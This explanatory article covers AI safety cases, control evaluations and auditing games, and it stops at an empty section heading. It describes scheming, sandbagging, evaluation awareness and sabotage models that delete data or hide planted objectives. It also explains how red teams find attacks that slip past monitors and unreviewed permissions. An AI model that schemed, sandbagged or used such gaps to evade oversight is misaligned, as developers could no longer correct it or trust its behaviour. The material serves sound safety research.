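# Adversarial red teams in AI control evaluations and safety cases

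## Safety cases, control evaluations and the teams that test them

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that using a system in a specified setting would be safe enough. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. Since about 2024, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models) have been adopting the format, or something close to it, to justify releasing a model or using it inside the company. A red team is a group of people or AI systems assigned to make a safety measure or safety argument fail. Safety cases need red teams because the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

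Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their systems were safe by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a firm could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces a reviewer. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that adopted safety cases later.

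Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments (why the system meets the objectives), evidence (the support for the arguments) and scope (the conditions under which the safety case holds). In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope includes an allowance for later improvements to the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

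### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to write changes to the company's in-house software. Its safety case might run like this:

- Top claim: for the next six months the agent can do this work with an acceptably low risk of serious sabotage.
  - Supporting claim 1: reviewers will stop any seriously harmful change before it takes effect. Evidence: over four weeks a red team submitted harmful changes in the agent's name, and the reviewers stopped every one.
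  - Supporting claim 2: the agent cannot affect the company's systems except by submitting changes for review. Evidence: engineers audited the agent's permissions in March and found no other route.

Both supporting claims are load-bearing, meaning that the top claim fails if either of them does. A reader now learns that in May the company also let the agent run maintenance jobs on live systems, and that nobody reviews those jobs. This is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. The March audit describes a set-up that no longer exists, so the company has lost its reason for believing claim 2, although the agent may still be harmless. A full argument, with evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion would be a counter-case.

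Real documents are much longer but have the same structure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that assess the catastrophic risk from its models and work much like safety cases. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop the harm from several other forms of misalignment. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

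### Scheming and control evaluations

A scheming model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. One way to rule out harm from scheming is to show that the model is incapable of it. For *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind built tests of whether a model can work out the details of its own deployment and reason about how to get around oversight, two abilities they regard as prerequisites for scheming. They argue that a model that fails these tests very probably could not scheme successfully in real use, and on that basis they made a "scheming inability" safety case for the Gemini models of the time.

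The argument holds only as long as the models keep failing the tests. A scheming model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and then underperform on purpose (sandbagging), so a low score may not show that it lacks the ability. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A control evaluation avoids having to determine what the model wants. The testers assume that it is scheming and check whether the safety measures around it would still prevent serious harm. They can't obtain a genuinely scheming model on demand, so the red team prompts or trains a model to act like one. The blue team designs and defends the safety measures. A referee, which some groups call a green team, sets the rules and judges disputes, such as whether an outcome counts as serious harm.

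The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used control as an example when it described its work on safety cases in 2024. It noted that anyone who cites a control evaluation has had to choose a deployment environment, a set of control mechanisms and the limits on the red team, including whether the team may keep refining its attacks. The limits matter because a blue team that withstands weeks of attempts by people who know the system well has shown more than one that withstands a single attempt by people new to it.

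In a related exercise called an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. This tests the investigators' methods, whereas a control evaluation tests the safeguards.

### Attacking the system and attacking the argument

The name "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which American military planners had a red team play the Soviet side and a blue team play their own. Intelligence agencies also applied the idea to written judgements. In 1976 the CIA had a panel of outside experts, Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic forces from the same intelligence. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed control evaluations in December 2023.

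Red teams in AI safety attack both systems and the safety cases made for them. A team attacking a system tries to make it fail, for example by getting a harmful change past the reviewers. Other teams try to show that the safety case's argument does not support its conclusion, which they may do without touching the system.

A safety case can fail even if the system withstands the red team's attack. Suppose the software company's red team hears about the maintenance jobs, gets the same permission as the agent, spends another month on the attack and still cannot do serious harm. The safety case still fails because it depends on claim 2, which is false. The company could fix it by replacing claim 2 with a narrower claim, that the maintenance jobs give the agent no means of serious harm, and citing the new test. Until someone does that, management is relying on an argument with a false premise.

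This matters even though the agent is apparently safe, because people go on using a safety case after the first decision. Buhl and colleagues say one benefit of the format is that it lets a developer see how overall safety changes when a piece of evidence changes, such as when a safeguard stops working. A manager who still believes claim 2 will assume that everything passes through review, and so will think it harmless to widen the agent's permissions a second time.

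Conversely, a reader who takes the evidence at face value may find no fault in the reasoning, even though a hands-on team can break the review process in an afternoon. A hands-on team that gets a harmful change into live software can point to that change, while a team that attacks an argument usually finishes with a judgement that the people who wrote it can dispute.

### Why a developer would want a hostile reader

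People who have spent months building a model and its safeguards tend to look for evidence that the safeguards work, even when they are honest. They test the attacks they have thought of, which they have already defended against. The problem is worst for claims of completeness. Claim 7 in Anthropic's August report is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that its account of how things could go wrong is good enough to base the assessment on. The people who wrote that account are badly placed to notice what is missing from it.

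Their employer also gains from release, because a delay postpones revenue and gives competitors time to advance. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, that work towards its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate.

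Buhl and colleagues report an older criticism of safety cases in other industries, which is that they give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Little empirical evidence exists on whether safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do. A red team addresses only part of the criticism, because it can make a bad safety case harder to approve but cannot supply the missing science that a good one needs.

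### What the official documents require

Developers included the idea in their policies early. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, in May 2024. AISI noted that one of the framework's protection levels was "safety case with red team validation". In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the use of safety cases to every critical capability level, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A corporate governance body had to approve the safety case before general release.

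Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, is the newest of the four versions that Google DeepMind lists. The company still writes a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and an internal governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework now lists red teaming, along with automated evaluations, as an example of how to test the safeguards, but it doesn't assign anyone to attack the safety case itself.

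Google also does not have to write a safety case when a model reaches the threshold closest to scheming. Google calls this threshold a tracked capability level, and a model reaches it when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". From then on, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. A safety case is required only at the higher levels, where models substantially speed up or fully automate AI research. Google may publish more than this minimum. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control and another on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk, which a hostile reader would want to examine first.

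Anthropic's wording has moved further. AISI found "affirmative cases" in the company's early sketch of its rules for more dangerous models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as requiring an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. Two weeks later a complete rewrite took effect. In version 3.4, in force since July, the phrase is "strong argument", and it belongs mostly to a list of recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. (It would hold itself to that standard if it had a clear lead in highly capable models.)

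The company is now firmly committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Before a report is approved, staff collect internal feedback focused on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This feedback is the closest the policy comes to a red team for the argument, though the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision. External review is compulsory when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The only other trigger is a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

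Attacks on safeguards can be judged against a clearer standard. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's sets a comparable target for finding flaws in an argument.

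Outsiders have nonetheless begun to read the arguments closely. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of employees. The following month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but disputed part of Anthropic's case because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

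AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, approached safety cases through research. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It proposed working on sketches instead, each setting out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need, and offered to red-team them informally to find their limitations. Its partners included two frontier developers and, for the work on control, Redwood Research.

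The institute wanted safety cases to draw on failed attacks as well as on positive evidence. It counted a failed attack as evidence only if there was a separate argument that the red team was capable enough and had good reason to try. The software company's safety case has no such argument. It would need a third supporting claim, about the people who spent four weeks submitting harmful changes, and evidence that they were good at it.

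## How a red team plays the part of a scheming model

The software company's four-week test with harmful changes was a rough control evaluation. People wrote the changes and submitted them in the agent's name, so the company learned little about what the agent could write if it tried to do damage. Nobody recorded what the red team knew about the review process, or whether the reviewers changed their habits halfway through. In a full control evaluation, the testers settle these questions before the attack begins.

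### Why the testers assume bad intent

Testers can try to measure intent directly. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI simulated how models working inside AI companies might behave when they help with safety research. Sabotage in such a test reveals the model's intent, but a model that behaves well may be harmless or may have noticed the test. Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates frontier models, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that this problem increasingly affects tests for deception.

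A control evaluation avoids it by splitting the risk into two factors:

chance of harm from scheming = chance that the model is scheming × chance that it succeeds if it is

Nobody can yet measure the first factor reliably, but it cannot exceed 1. If the testers show that the second factor is at most 0.1%, the chance of harm is also at most 0.1%, whatever the model's goals are. The essay *extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* describes control evaluations as a way to put an upper bound on the second factor. *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, suggests a similar limit of less than a 0.1% chance of data theft over the lifetime of a deployment.

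The remaining question is whether the model could defeat the measures if it tried. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on a conference that Redwood Research and the nonprofit FAR.AI held in April, calls this focus on ability the most valuable feature of the approach, because experiments can test a model's ability more easily than its motives.

Assuming that a model is scheming has a drawback. In *AI Control*, Phuong argues that control gives much stronger assurance than alignment testing in the near term, but worries that developers might use control to justify deploying models they know to be misaligned, a problem that control does not fix.

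### The claim, the setting and the adversary

*Safety Cases* (2024) has developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including the supporting infrastructure, and then break down the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific ones, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the server. The software company might claim that for six months no change written by the agent will expose customer data or disable the billing system. A red team can try to make such a specific claim false.

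The testers also need realistic work for the model to do. UK AISI lists some conditions that are hard to meet together. Frontier models should be reasonably good at the main tasks and weaker models much worse, or the blue team could win by giving all the work to a weak model that nobody suspects. The harmful side task should need no permissions beyond those the main task needs, or the blue team could flag any use of the extra permissions. And it should be possible to tell both teams what the harmful side tasks may be. The institute thinks converting records of real AI use may be the most promising way to build such settings.

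The testers then decide what the imagined schemer knows and can do. According to Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, the organization's researchers usually assume that the model consistently works against the safety measures, plans well without leaving any visible trace of its reasoning, and coordinates with its other copies. They also assume it knows exactly which safety measures it faces and a good deal about the tasks it will receive.

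Each of these is at least plausible. A model may have read about the company's safety measures in its training data, or noticed them while working. Phuong points out that a company will tend to use its best model for most jobs, so if that model is misaligned, much of the company's AI workforce is too. Measures that hold against such an adversary should also hold against a weaker one. Redwood Research adds the practical reason that these abilities are hard to test. A scheming model may hide a skill, and training meant to bring it out may instead teach it to a model that never had it.

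The researchers measure the model's skill at carrying out the plan, which is the one thing they do not assume. The red team may study the kind of task the model will get and rehearse for as long as the rules allow, but it does not see the particular tasks in the test. At the software company, the red team could read last year's requests and practise against a copy of the review process, but the stand-in model would still have to write its harmful change for a request that nobody had prepared it for. If 3 of 100 such changes got through, the testers would put the chance of success at 3%. They would not conclude that the system is completely unsafe just because the reviewers can miss a serious change.

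### The blue team commits first

Soto (2025) describes the procedure in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk on work at UK AISI. The blue team chooses its measures and writes them down. The red team then builds a model designed to defeat those measures, and the testers run the model against them.

The blue team writes down its measures before the red team attacks because a scheming model in a real deployment would also face measures already in place and could adapt to them. If the red team went first, the blue team could tune its measures to the attacks it had seen, and success would show only that it can stop an attack it knows about. The written record also shows which version of the measures the result applies to. If the blue team improved its measures during the run, the score would not apply to any single version.

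The red team normally gets to read the record. Redwood Research compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Redwood admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a developer may have far more control over what its models learn than the United States had over what the Kremlin learned.

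### Building the stand-in model and making the harm harmless

A deployment may involve several models, and the red team need not replace all of them. *extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* proposes that the red team keep a model if its behaviour in the test is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety, and replace the rest. Soto says that there is not yet a clear line between the two groups, although some models are so small that the testers can be sure they are not competently misaligned.

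To get a good stand-in, the red team may have to train a model as well as prompt it, because a model that really was scheming might deliberately attack badly when told to attack. A person can also play the part. METR's David Rein was told to imagine being an "evil Claude" while spending three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

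To keep the stand-in from breaking the real billing system, the testers work on a copy with no connection to customers and choose a harmless event to represent the harm. For instance, a worthless file the size of the model's weights can take the place of the weights. The harmless event has to be about as hard to bring about as the real harm, or the test will make the real harm look easier or harder to cause than it is. CeSIA warns that training a model to attack is itself risky and calls for isolation and limited internet access during the exercise.

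The testers also need an independent way to know that the harm occurred. If they rely on the blue team's own measures to judge whether a change was harmful, they will count every harmful change those measures miss as safe. At the software company, the red team could give the referee a sealed list of the changes it had sabotaged.

### Scoring by the worst case

Suppose the company is choosing between two defences, and the red team has three types of attack. The table gives the share of each type that each defence catches.

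| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type 1 | 95% | 75% |
| Attack type 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Attack type 3 | 40% | 72% |
| Average | 75% | 72.3% |
| Worst case | 40% | 70% |

Defence A catches more attacks on average, which would be the right measure if the three types turned up equally often, as accidents might. If the first two types are equally common, A still catches more overall as long as the third makes up less than about 38% of attacks. But a scheming model that knows it faces A will use the third type every time, and A will catch only 40% of its attempts. Against B its best choice is the second type, which B catches 70% of the time. B is therefore the better defence against an adversary that can choose its attack, which is why testers score a set of measures by its result against the best attack the red team can find.

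Suppose the red team never thinks of the third type. It reports a worst case of 90% for A and 70% for B, so the company picks A. The company believes that at most one attack in ten will get through, but a scheming model that thinks of the third type will succeed six times in ten. If the company had picked B, missing the third type would have done no harm, because B does worst against an attack that the red team did try. A worst-case score covers only the attacks the red team thought of, so its accuracy depends heavily on how strong the red team is.

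B could also be unsafe despite winning. If one uncaught attack is enough for disaster, and the company would shut the agent down the first time it caught one, the chance of disaster with B is 30%. If disaster takes three uncaught attacks in a row, and each attempt is independent, the chance falls to 2.7% with B and 21.6% with A. It falls below CeSIA's 0.1% only if disaster takes at least six uncaught attacks in a row with B, or fourteen with A.

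A blue team could stop every attack by rejecting all of the agent's work, so the testers also run the original model, without any instruction to attack, and measure how much useful work gets done with the safeguards switched on. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* reports that, in a simple programming setting, the researchers could make a model substantially safer without giving up much of its performance. The trade-off is often less favourable. For example, CeSIA notes that raising the share of actions that people review from 0.1% to 1% may add little safety while greatly increasing the cost.

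### Revising the measures and knowing when to stop

After each round, the blue team revises its defences based on what went wrong. The software company might run both defences together, so that an attack has to get past each of them. If their mistakes were independent, only 60% × 28%, or about 17%, of third-type attacks would succeed, and the worst-case detection rate would rise to 83%. If A also misses every attack that B misses, the worst-case rate is 72%, hardly better than B alone. The red team has to attack the combination to show how much the mistakes overlap, because the separate miss rates don't reveal this, and it may find a fourth type of attack.

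The red team should always have the last turn, because a blue team that has just seen an attack can write a rule that stops that exact attack but not similar ones. This raises the blue team's score without making the system much safer. Holding some attacks back until the final round helps expose such rules.

The referee should fix the stopping rule at the start, because a blue team that can stop whenever it likes will tend to stop when its recent results look good. The exercise might end when the agreed time runs out, or when further effort no longer brings the red team more success. It might also end because no practical set of measures meets the limit, in which case the developer has learned that it should not deploy the model this way.

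### What the referee has to decide

Soto wants the referee to consult outside experts and to be impartial, which depends partly on who it works for. Most of the referee's decisions are about how much help to give the red team.

Soto gives an example of a red team getting too much help. Careful tests that allow for sandbagging may show that a model lacks some ability, yet the red team could train that ability into its stand-in. The stand-in would then be stronger than the model the company means to deploy, so the referee would probably forbid the training. Redwood Research sees a similar problem if the red team may use automated search to find tricks and then teach them to the stand-in. A blue team that has to withstand such stand-ins may spend money guarding against a danger that doesn't exist, or abandon a safe and useful deployment.

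Giving the red team too little help is more dangerous than giving it too much, because it makes the safety measures look more effective than they are. For example, a referee might withhold the description of the safety measures from the red team because they are confidential. That would be reasonable only if the model could not learn about them.

The referee also rules on which attacks count, and should allow any attack that uses permissions the agent has in practice. Suppose the referee at the software company allowed the red team only to submit changes for review, because that is how the company describes the agent's job. The red team would then never try the maintenance jobs, which nobody reviews. The referee can exclude an attack that works only because of a fault in the test copy, provided someone has checked that the live system does not have the same fault. The blue team can cheat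 in a similar way if its measures detect the test and become stricter during it.

### Does a stand-in behave like a real schemer?

Nobody has a confirmed scheming model to compare the stand-in with. Researchers call models with deliberately induced faults "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early proposal for such research, acknowledged a trade-off between showing that a failure can happen and studying how it arises in a realistic setting.

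*three types of model organism* argues that the stand-ins in control evaluations should be harder to stop than a real schemer, so that measures which stop them would stop a real schemer too. They don't have to be lifelike. One commenter objected that calling this the "hope" seemed a bad attitude to security, and added that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. The reply was that testers need good reason to believe the stand-in is the harder case.

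CeSIA lists some advantages a red team has over a real schemer. The red team can work on a plan for weeks or months, whereas a real schemer might have to decide in a moment. The red team also has full information about the control measures and can learn from failed attempts, while a schemer that failed once would probably be shut down.

These are good reasons to think that the stand-in has a better plan, but it may be worse at carrying the plan out if the training that turned it into an adversary damaged it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports standard tests of existing model organisms, most of which had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. One produced properly formed reasoning only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In one group, 15% of the answers mentioned names from the fictional documents used in training, sometimes in reply to questions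 unrelated to AI.

Other researchers disputed how much this meant. One of the developers of the model with the broken reasoning replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning, and that their main results came from other models. Another commenter thought the drop in coherence might reflect a real effect but found the rest of the evidence weak. Most of the models were built for other purposes, such as testing auditors or studying character, so the results apply to control evaluations only by analogy.

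A stand-in that is more dangerous than a real schemer does no harm to the safety case. But if the stand-in is clumsy or gives itself away with odd remarks, the blue team will catch it more easily than a real schemer, and the score will be too high. Arcadia Alignment notes that a stand-in is better if it pursues its goal coherently. Testers can check for this problem by comparing the stand-in with the original model on ordinary work. If the stand-in is noticeably worse, a good result against it is weak evidence.

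Building several stand-ins by different methods would also help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results, which concern a model's inner workings, depend strongly and unpredictably on how the researchers trained the model organism. If the same is true of attacks, a result from a single stand-in may depend largely on how the red team made it. The paper proposes judging model organisms on several criteria, including whether their written reasoning and internal activity still look natural.

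### Worst-case assumptions can be too strict or too mild

Redwood Research acknowledges that its assumptions lead testers to undervalue cheap measures that probably work against real models but would fail against a perfect planner. The assumptions can also become absurd. In one study, researchers used heavy computation to find the schemer's best strategy, then assumed the schemer would use it, though no model could plausibly have worked it out internally. They did so because no other assumption about the schemer's choice seemed as principled.

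The post's author now thinks that about half of control research should make these assumptions, and is less enthusiastic about them than a year earlier. They appealed partly because a regulator could demand a simple test that is hard to game, and the author no longer expects companies to face such a demand soon. *extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* suggests starting with a very harsh stand-in, which keeps the test simple, and relaxing the assumptions only if the result shows unacceptable risk. This seems sensible as long as the developer has evidence for each relaxation. Without that evidence, the developer could keep dropping assumptions until the system passes.

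The same assumptions can also be too mild. CeSIA says the method fails if a model can find attacks that people would not understand even after long study, because a human red team could not then produce the worst-case attack. Some dangerous models also don't behave like schemers. *ControlConf 2026* describes models that mostly aim to score well on the current task and may do careless work where nobody can easily check it. A red team looking for deliberate sabotage could miss this carelessness completely.

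Whether the assumptions are too strict or too mild therefore depends on the model. Redwood Research thinks it is plausible that the first schemers will be weaker than control evaluations assume, that later ones will match the assumptions, and that some after that will be far more powerful. Control evaluations would overstate the danger from the first group and could not establish safety against the last.

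### When the deployment no longer matches the test

Outside testers may be testing the wrong system. *blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage* (2026) points out that they usually have to guess what a company's internal deployment looks like, and proposes that they write a detailed specification and send it to the company. A coding agent there would fill in the real permissions and safety measures and run the test. In May the author thought coding agents were not yet reliable enough for this but expected them to be by the end of the year. The company would still decide which results to release, and the author concedes that in an adversarial relationship the test "would mean nothing".

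Even a test of the right system goes out of date, because reviewers who know a red team is at work are likely to be more alert than they will be six months later. Soto worries that employees may skip part of the procedure out of laziness or malice, and that a misaligned model would quickly notice and take advantage. Soto proposes finding out in advance what happens when one measure fails. If the software company runs both of its defences and B stops working without anyone noticing, the worst case drops from as much as 83% to 40%.

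The developer can also specify in the safety case which kinds of task, amount of work and model version it covers, and repeat the evaluation when any of these changes. That would have caught the maintenance jobs. But it takes a lot of calendar time and research hours, which Soto counts among developers' scarcest resources. If an evaluation takes a month, few companies will repeat it every time someone gives an agent a new permission.

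## Exercises in which a red team hides a flaw and others look for it

A developer might hope to avoid some of this repetition by examining the model itself. A new permission lets an agent do more without changing its inclinations, so the software company would worry less about each one if it knew that its agent had no hidden aims. Researchers call this kind of examination an alignment audit. The auditors talk to the model, put it in tempting situations and sometimes study its inner workings or training data. Anthropic audits its models before release, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "adversarial auditing" alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

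When an audit finds nothing, the company can't tell whether the model has no hidden aims or the auditors missed them. An auditing game tests the auditors on a model with a known flaw, which a red team trains into the model and records. The auditors receive the model without this record, along with a set of tools and a time limit. They report what they think is wrong, and a referee compares their answer with the record. Their success rate over many games is an estimate of how often they would find a flaw of that sort.

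In an auditing game at the software company, the red team might train a version of the agent that quietly leaves security checks out of certain programs. The auditors would win if they noticed this behavior, even if the company's reviewers would have approved all of those programs. In a control evaluation, those approvals would count as a failure.

### Four teams and one model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits, and ran one with four teams. They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned about a set of invented biases in these reward models and tried to write answers that matched them, whether or not this helped the user. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where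 it didn't belong.

The four teams had three days to find the objective. The three that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, which would put outside evaluators at a disadvantage, since they often get less of it than a developer's own staff. But the evidence is thin, because even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. More games would settle this, but a person who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Auditors also vary in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results as nearly impossible.

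### AI agents as auditors

AI agents avoid both problems, because researchers can start as many identical copies as they like, none of which has been given the answer. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an agent to play the game that the four human teams had played. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

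About four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would do as well, since the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or roughly 43%. But this holds only if someone could recognize the right answer among the copies' answers. A real audit has no record to check against, so the pooling has to identify the right answer as well as produce it.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most in this game, which fits the experience of the human teams. However, Anthropic warns that the results may be unrepresentative because the researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent.

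Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but left a person with many suspicious transcripts to read. The flaws differed between exercises, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a real audit has to both confirm suspected flaws and find ones that nobody suspects, and confirming them is presumably easier.

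### A game about sandbagging

The flaws in these games were things that the models did. A model can also hide something it is able to do, which is harder to spot because a low score has an innocent explanation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game that UK AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on at least one test, and three were benign. The blue team, also three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. (They were the blue team because the detection methods under test were theirs.)

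To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each benign model. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that the referee found reasonably clear.

The teams first played a practice game with simple models, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours and missed one sandbagger. The final game used harder models and had two phases:

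| | Time | What the blue team could do | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 160 person-hours | Read answers, try prompts, study internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Phase 2 | 80 person-hours | Also train the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly identified all three benign models as sandbaggers. The red team had given some models harmless oddities that made them look suspicious. The blue team did not learn its results before the second phase, in which training the models exposed the sandbagger it had missed.

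Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to detect it. This may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, but an auditor still can't use it to determine whether the model was hiding something.

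The result casts doubt on the detection methods but does not establish how reliable they are. The exercise involved only ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which might make them harder to catch than a model that learned to do so by accident. But a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals might be harder to restore to full performance than these were.

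### Why some of the models must be flawless

The blue team's scores look even worse compared with what it could have scored without examining the models. Accusing all five models would have scored two out of five, and accusing none would have scored three. If the game had included only the two sandbaggers, accusing every model would have earned a perfect score.

Flawless models serve as the control group. Without them, a high success rate may show only that the investigators tend to call any model flawed. The four teams of Marks and colleagues examined a single, flawed model, so the exercise could show whether a team missed a flaw, but not whether it tended to raise false alarms. Requiring the teams to name the model's particular objective gave some protection, since they could not succeed just by calling every model suspicious.

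False alarms matter because most models that an auditor sees may be free of the flaw. Suppose one model in twenty is flawed, and auditors catch 90% of flawed models but also accuse 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, they will correctly accuse 45 and wrongly accuse 285. About six in seven accusations will be false, and a developer who has to delay a release for each accusation will soon stop taking them seriously.

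If the red team left the benign control models untouched, the investigators could identify the sandbaggers by signs of recent training, without looking for the flaw itself. AISI therefore let the red team alter the benign models too. These had to stay benign, so none could score more than five percentage points below the model it came from on any test in the game. To show that it had an ability to hide, each sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher on some task once the red team switched the underperformance off.

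### Auditing games in 2026

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its procedure for auditing models before release. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and used two benign versions as controls. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who also reviews the results in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review these.

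Bowman sorted all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, which would have met AISI's thresholds. Tossing a coin for each model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

The automated agent did much worse on its own, with its summaries and average scores exposing only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

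The controls made this game harder. Both benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models, probably because of their extra training. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the controls had behaved as well as the commercial models, the average scores would have exposed every saboteur. The automated agent would then have seemed able to do the audit alone.

The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the game showed only that the procedure works in an easy case. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep their flaws secret. In *AuditBench*, they released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

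Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. Lenient conditions helped the agent reach both figures, since it knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, it could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. All 56 models were flawed, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

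The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned its planted behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. The hidden objective in the 2025 games also came from documents, so those games may have been among the easier ones.

The value of access is also less clear than it seemed in 2025. In *AuditBench*, tools for inspecting the model's internals helped with some of the document-trained models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did little for the harder models and sometimes made the auditing agent perform worse. This was partly because the agent often failed to use a tool or could not tell a real clue from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might benefit more from the same access.

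Auditors also tend to find the kinds of flaws their tests are designed to reveal. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from an automated red-teaming program, it identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The program's standard scenarios mostly gave the model chances to commit serious sabotage, and a model with excessive concern for animals may have no reason to commit it.

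### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

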